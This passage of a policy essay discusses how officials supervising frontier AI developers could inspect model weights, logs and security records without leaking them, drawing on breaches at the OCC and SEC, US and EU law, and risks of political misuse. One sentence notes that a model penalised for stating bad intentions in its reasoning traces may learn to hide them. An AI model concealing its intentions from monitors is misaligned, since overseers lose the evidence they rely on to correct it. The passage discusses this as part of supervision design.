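Government examiners who know a model well enough to judge an auditor's warning will have seen information that criminals, rivals and foreign states want. The main objection to giving them this access is that governments lose secrets and sometimes misuse them. Wills accepts that hackers could target supervisors. Hackers have already stolen information from two American financial regulators, both of which have described the thefts.

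### Two thefts from financial regulators

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft, which hosts the OCC's email, warned the agency of unusual activity involving an administrator account and staff mailboxes. The next day the OCC confirmed that an intruder was using the account and disabled it. On 8 April the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a major incident, because the compromised emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances that supervisors used in examinations. The OCC's acting head, Rodney Hood, admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

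The intruder accessed more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails between May 2023 and February 2025, according to Banking Dive, which cited a Bloomberg report on a draft letter to Congress.

Banks waited a long time to learn what information the OCC breach had exposed. In a letter to their chief executives on 14 April, the OCC (2025) said that it was still reviewing the emails and would tell a bank if it found that the intruder had seen information about that bank. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that some banks had learned from the press how serious the breach was. In a letter covered by American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses*, bank trade groups contrasted this wait with the 36 hours that banks have to report a serious incident of their own.

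JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup, which was under tighter OCC oversight than its peers, continued, although a source told Banking Dive that it had never sent classified information by email anyway. A former OCC enforcement lawyer called the banks' move a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them. That seems too strong, because OCC examiners working inside the banks could still read what they needed. But the episode is a warning for AI supervisors, because a developer that wanted to share less could use a leak as a respectable excuse.

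The other theft was from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Listed companies file their reports through the SEC's EDGAR system, and can first send a test file to check that EDGAR will accept the real one. Some companies put their unpublished earnings in these test files. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker took such files in 2016 and passed them to traders, who made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements.

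The SEC discovered the intrusion in 2016, but its chairman, Jay Clayton, learned of it only in August 2017, a few months after he took office. Another commissioner, Piwowar, wrote that he had also just learned of it (*Statement on Cybersecurity*, 2017). According to Law360's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*, the SEC first told the public that it didn't believe the hacker had obtained personal information, then had to correct this. A regulator can therefore be as slow as an AI company to report bad news to its leaders and the public.

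The SEC didn't need the information it lost, because invented numbers would have tested EDGAR just as well. The OCC needed much of what it lost but had left it in staff mailboxes. An AI regulator could avoid the SEC's mistake by collecting less, and the OCC's by leaving documents on the developer's systems. It would also have more to lose, because stolen model weights stay useful for as long as the model does, while unpublished earnings are worthless to a thief once the company announces them.

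### Reading documents without taking copies

In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) agreed on a common way to handle the most sensitive documents they request from banks. Under their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank tells examiners which requested documents it considers highly sensitive. These might include network diagrams or detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the bank's systems.

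If the examiners agree, they can read the document at the bank, view it on the bank's own systems or accept a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve. Banks therefore gained some say over where officials read a document but still cannot stop them from reading it.

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants to go further. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that firms withhold penetration test results and detailed network diagrams from regulators, and share other security information through oral briefings where possible. This would be a bad rule for AI, because the security of model weights is one of the things a supervisor most needs to check, and a supervisor can hardly check it through a briefing from the people responsible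 for it.

The bank regulators also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if someone may have stolen its confidential information. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach to Protect Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), the 72 hours start only when the agency has good reason to suspect a breach and has identified the affected banks. In the OCC case, the second condition might have let the agency keep its promise while some banks waited more than two months. An AI regulator could instead warn every developer it supervises straight away and confirm later which ones had lost information.

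### What officials need, and where they should see it

The case for reading a document only on the developer's premises depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much the document tells a supervisor. The ratings below are judgements, and some would change with the model:

| Information | Harm if it leaks | Value to a supervisor | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, summaries of tests | Low | Moderate | Developer sends it |
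| Incident reports | Moderate, higher if a flaw is still open | High | Developer sends them at once, without details that would help an attacker |
| Training plans | Rivals and traders could profit | High, as an early warning | Developer sends dates and computing power; officials view the rest on its systems |
| Minutes and records of staff concerns | Moderate | High | Officials view them on the developer's systems and copy the important ones |
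| Logs and reasoning traces | Exposes users' private conversations | High | Officials search them on the developer's systems, with names removed |
| Full results of biological and cyber tests | Severe, if they contain working methods | High | Officials read them on the premises |
| Security arrangements | Severe | High | Officials read them on the premises |
| Model weights | Severe and irreversible | High for testing, low for keeping a copy | Officials test the model on the developer's computers |
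| Training algorithms | Severe for the company, since rivals could catch up | Usually low | Officials ask questions and leave the code alone |

Training algorithms, the methods and code that turn data into a model, are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A supervisor mostly wants to know what the finished model does, which the code wouldn't reveal. But some details of training do matter to a supervisor. For example, if a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning traces, the model may learn to hide them, which would make the traces much less useful as evidence. A supervisor should therefore ask whether the developer has done this, but a written answer, with a penalty for lying, would usually be enough.

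Senator Warner's July bill would require developers to give their model weights to the NSA. The agency could then test a model without the developer watching, and use classified questions about weapons that it could never send to a company. But this would also create a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. Officials could get most of the same benefit by installing a sealed computer at the developer's site. The developer would load the model onto it but couldn't observe the test. This would take longer to set up, and both sides would have to trust the computer.

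Supervision will itself create some secrets. For example, if officials compare how well five developers protect their weights, a thief could use their notes to choose which one to attack. The officials can't leave those notes with any of the developers, so the agency needs its own secure systems even if it copies almost nothing from them.

### Vetting, logs and on-site review

Supervisors would probably need security clearances before seeing any of this, and investigators would check their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. This can take months, and US clearances normally go only to citizens, although many leading AI researchers are from other countries. Vetting also doesn't determine which files each official should see. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a breach in 2023, and its inspector general later found that it still lacked controls on access to confidential supervisory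 information, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025) notes. A cleared official should be able to see the files needed for a particular task, but not every developer's files.

Logged access means recording who opened which document and when. Logs deter curious insiders and help investigators trace a leak, if someone reviews them. But SIFMA wants firms to host the documents and record what officials view, which would let a company infer what an inquiry was focusing on. If supervisors opened every file on one security alert, the company's managers could prepare their answers before being questioned. An outside body could hold the logs instead and release them to the company only after a suspected leak.

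On-site review slows examiners down. An examiner who could read a 20-page report in an hour over a secure connection might lose a day travelling to it, and a pathogen specialist shared between five developers would lose many days. Comparing companies is also harder when their documents are in different buildings. A secure connection to the developer's system avoids much of this difficulty but gives hackers another way in.

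Officials who leave without copies may also struggle to prove later what they read. They could record a cryptographic hash of each document, a short string computed from the file that would come out different if anyone altered it. The developer would keep the document under a legal duty to preserve it, and officials could check years later that it had not changed. Hashing costs almost nothing, and the hash would reveal nothing useful to a thief.

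### Limits in American law

American courts have long let agencies demand documents. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency has mainly had to show that it has authority over the subject, that its request is reasonably specific and that the documents are relevant.

Unannounced visits are harder to justify because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards.

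Even in those industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) requires a substantial public interest, a real need to inspect without a warrant, and rules that limit inspectors' discretion. Frontier AI has little history of regulation, which counts against treating it as a fifth such industry, though the government could reply that AI is more dangerous than scrapyards. Congress could avoid much of the dispute by providing for warrants, since a judge can approve a routine inspection without evidence of a crime. It could also require licensees to consent to inspections, as Wills's design roughly does, although courts don't uphold every licence condition.

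The leading case on trade secrets is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It objected when Congress let the EPA publish some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The court agreed that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it "takes" them. Whether it had done so depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

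| Date of submission | What the law said | Could disclosure or use by the EPA be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Made no promise to keep such data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Guaranteed secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto got fair compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Allowed use and disclosure on stated terms | No |

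Even for the middle period, Monsanto could only claim compensation and couldn't stop the programme. An AI law that states from the start who may see submitted information would therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge, at least for information submitted afterwards. Letting officials read a secret in confidence would be safer still, because Monsanto objected to publication and to helping its competitors.

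That second complaint matters for AI because Wills wants supervisors to pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If the law had promised to keep a developer's information secret, sharing a valuable method could require compensating that developer. Legislators could avoid this by explicitly allowing such sharing, but developers might then be less candid about their best work.

Developers could also argue that *Monsanto* doesn't apply to them. In that case, the Supreme Court treated a pesticide registration as a benefit the company received in return for its data. The court refused to treat permission to sell raisins the same way in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), describing *Monsanto* as a case about a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. A court would have to decide whether permission to sell a frontier model is a similar benefit or is closer to permission to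 sell raisins.

The restriction on compelled speech is probably the least predictable of these limits. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak, though states can require businesses to include plain facts about their products in advertising. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court blocked it even though the attorney general, who could demand these assessments, had to keep them confidential.

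A developer could argue that a duty to assess catastrophic risk likewise forces it to give an opinion. The state would answer that stolen weights and help with weapons are hazards of a product, whereas the California rule concerned lawful speech. Developers have started to make such arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law was a taking of its trade secrets and compelled speech.

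Public-records laws pose a smaller problem. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) confirmed that this covers information a company keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of privacy. A separate exemption protects reports on bank examinations. Congress could write a similar one for AI, but an overly broad exemption would also hide the regulator's own mistakes.

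### The European confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and its protections cover everything developers of general-purpose models hand over. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

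The duty of secrecy is clear, but nobody knows how courts will read "strictly necessary". A request for the records of one incident would surely qualify. A supervisor would have more trouble justifying a search through a company's alerts without a specific concern, although such a search might reveal a problem that nobody has reported. The duty to delete data could also make it harder to compare a developer's new answers with those from two years earlier.

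EU law also gives the public a right to request documents from the Commission. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If a model caused serious harm, a journalist would have a decent argument for seeing what the developer had told officials beforehand.

| | Fairly settled | Untested for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
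| US document demands | Agencies can demand relevant documents | Whether general laws reach models a company never sells |
| US inspections | A few industries have to accept them without a warrant | Whether AI development is one of those industries |
| US trade secrets | Breaking a promise of secrecy can require compensation | Whether permission to train or release a model is a government benefit |
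| US compelled speech | States can require plain facts in advertising | Whether a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk is an opinion |
| EU confidentiality | Officials have to keep trade secrets | How much a "strictly necessary" request can cover |

### Political misuse

Officials can follow all these rules and still use their power for the wrong purpose. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it, and had privately offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations in return for doing so. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if it were true, but didn't have to decide whether it was. The same department will house New York's new office for frontier AI.

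A supervisor of AI companies could abuse its discretion in a similar way, for example by hinting that a release would go more smoothly if the model answered questions about the president differently. A government with access to logs of people's private conversations might also be tempted to search them for critics or for immigrants without papers. The NSA might be tempted to use a model that is good at hacking for its own purposes.

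A legislature could prohibit officials from trying to influence a model's political views and from using what they learn for anything except preventing catastrophes. The restriction on use would be hard to enforce inside a classified programme. Removing names from logs before officials search them would be more reliable, since it doesn't depend on their good intentions.

Judicial review would catch some abuses. American courts can already overturn a final agency decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence, but informal pressure, such as a hint in a meeting, isn't a final decision. Courts are also slow. The government lifted the last of its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, before most lawsuits would have reached a ruling. In an emergency, though, a judge can suspend an order before ruling on the case.

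Judicial review is more useful when a statute lists narrow grounds for an order, because a judge can check the order against the list. Two bank regulators moved in this direction in April 2026, when they issued a final rule that prohibits supervisors from relying on "reputation risk", a vague concept that had let them object to a bank's lawful customers. The agencies said they removed the term from their guidance to base decisions on material financial risks (Mondo Visione, *US Federal Bank Agencies Remove Additional References to Reputation Risk*, 2026).

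For AI, such narrow triggers suit the power to stop a model better than the power to request information. But a hostile official could abuse the second power too, by flooding one developer with requests while leaving its rivals alone. An inspector general could compare the requests each company gets and ask for an explanation if one gets five times as many as its rivals.

Making the agency independent of the president would help, but American law limits Congress's power to do so. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't stop a president from dismissing an agency's single director at will. A president might therefore fire an honest director for refusing to punish a disfavoured company. Developers with political reasons to fear the government have a better case for narrow powers than those that dislike oversight, but an outsider may not be able to tell the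 two apart.

### Leaving the information with companies

Companies lose secrets as well. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about its AI technology. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI.

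Regulators may still be worse at security on average, partly because they have less money. Clayton told Congress in 2017 that private firms' spending on technology and security dwarfed the SEC's, according to FIA's *SEC hacked*. But access can also make a developer more secure, if supervisors find weaknesses and make the company fix them. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that good supervision would halve it. An agency with its own copy has a 5% chance of losing that copy, while one that only reads documents on the premises adds a 0.5% chance of helping a thief. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the risks as independent:

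| Arrangement | Chance that someone steals the weights in a year |
|---|---|
| No government access | 5% |
| Agency holds a copy, and the developer's security stays the same | 9.8% |
| Agency holds a copy and improves the developer's security | 7.4% |
| Agency reads on the premises and improves the developer's security | 3.0% |

With these figures, supervision reduces the risk of theft only if the agency doesn't keep a copy. If supervisors didn't improve the developer's security, even reading documents on the premises would raise the risk slightly, to about 5.5%. The security objection is therefore strong against Warner's July bill but fairly weak against letting officials read documents at the developer's office.

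A company that keeps all the information also decides who hears about a theft. Even California's reporting law does not require a developer to file an incident report if a foreign state steals the weights of its best model, as long as nobody is hurt.
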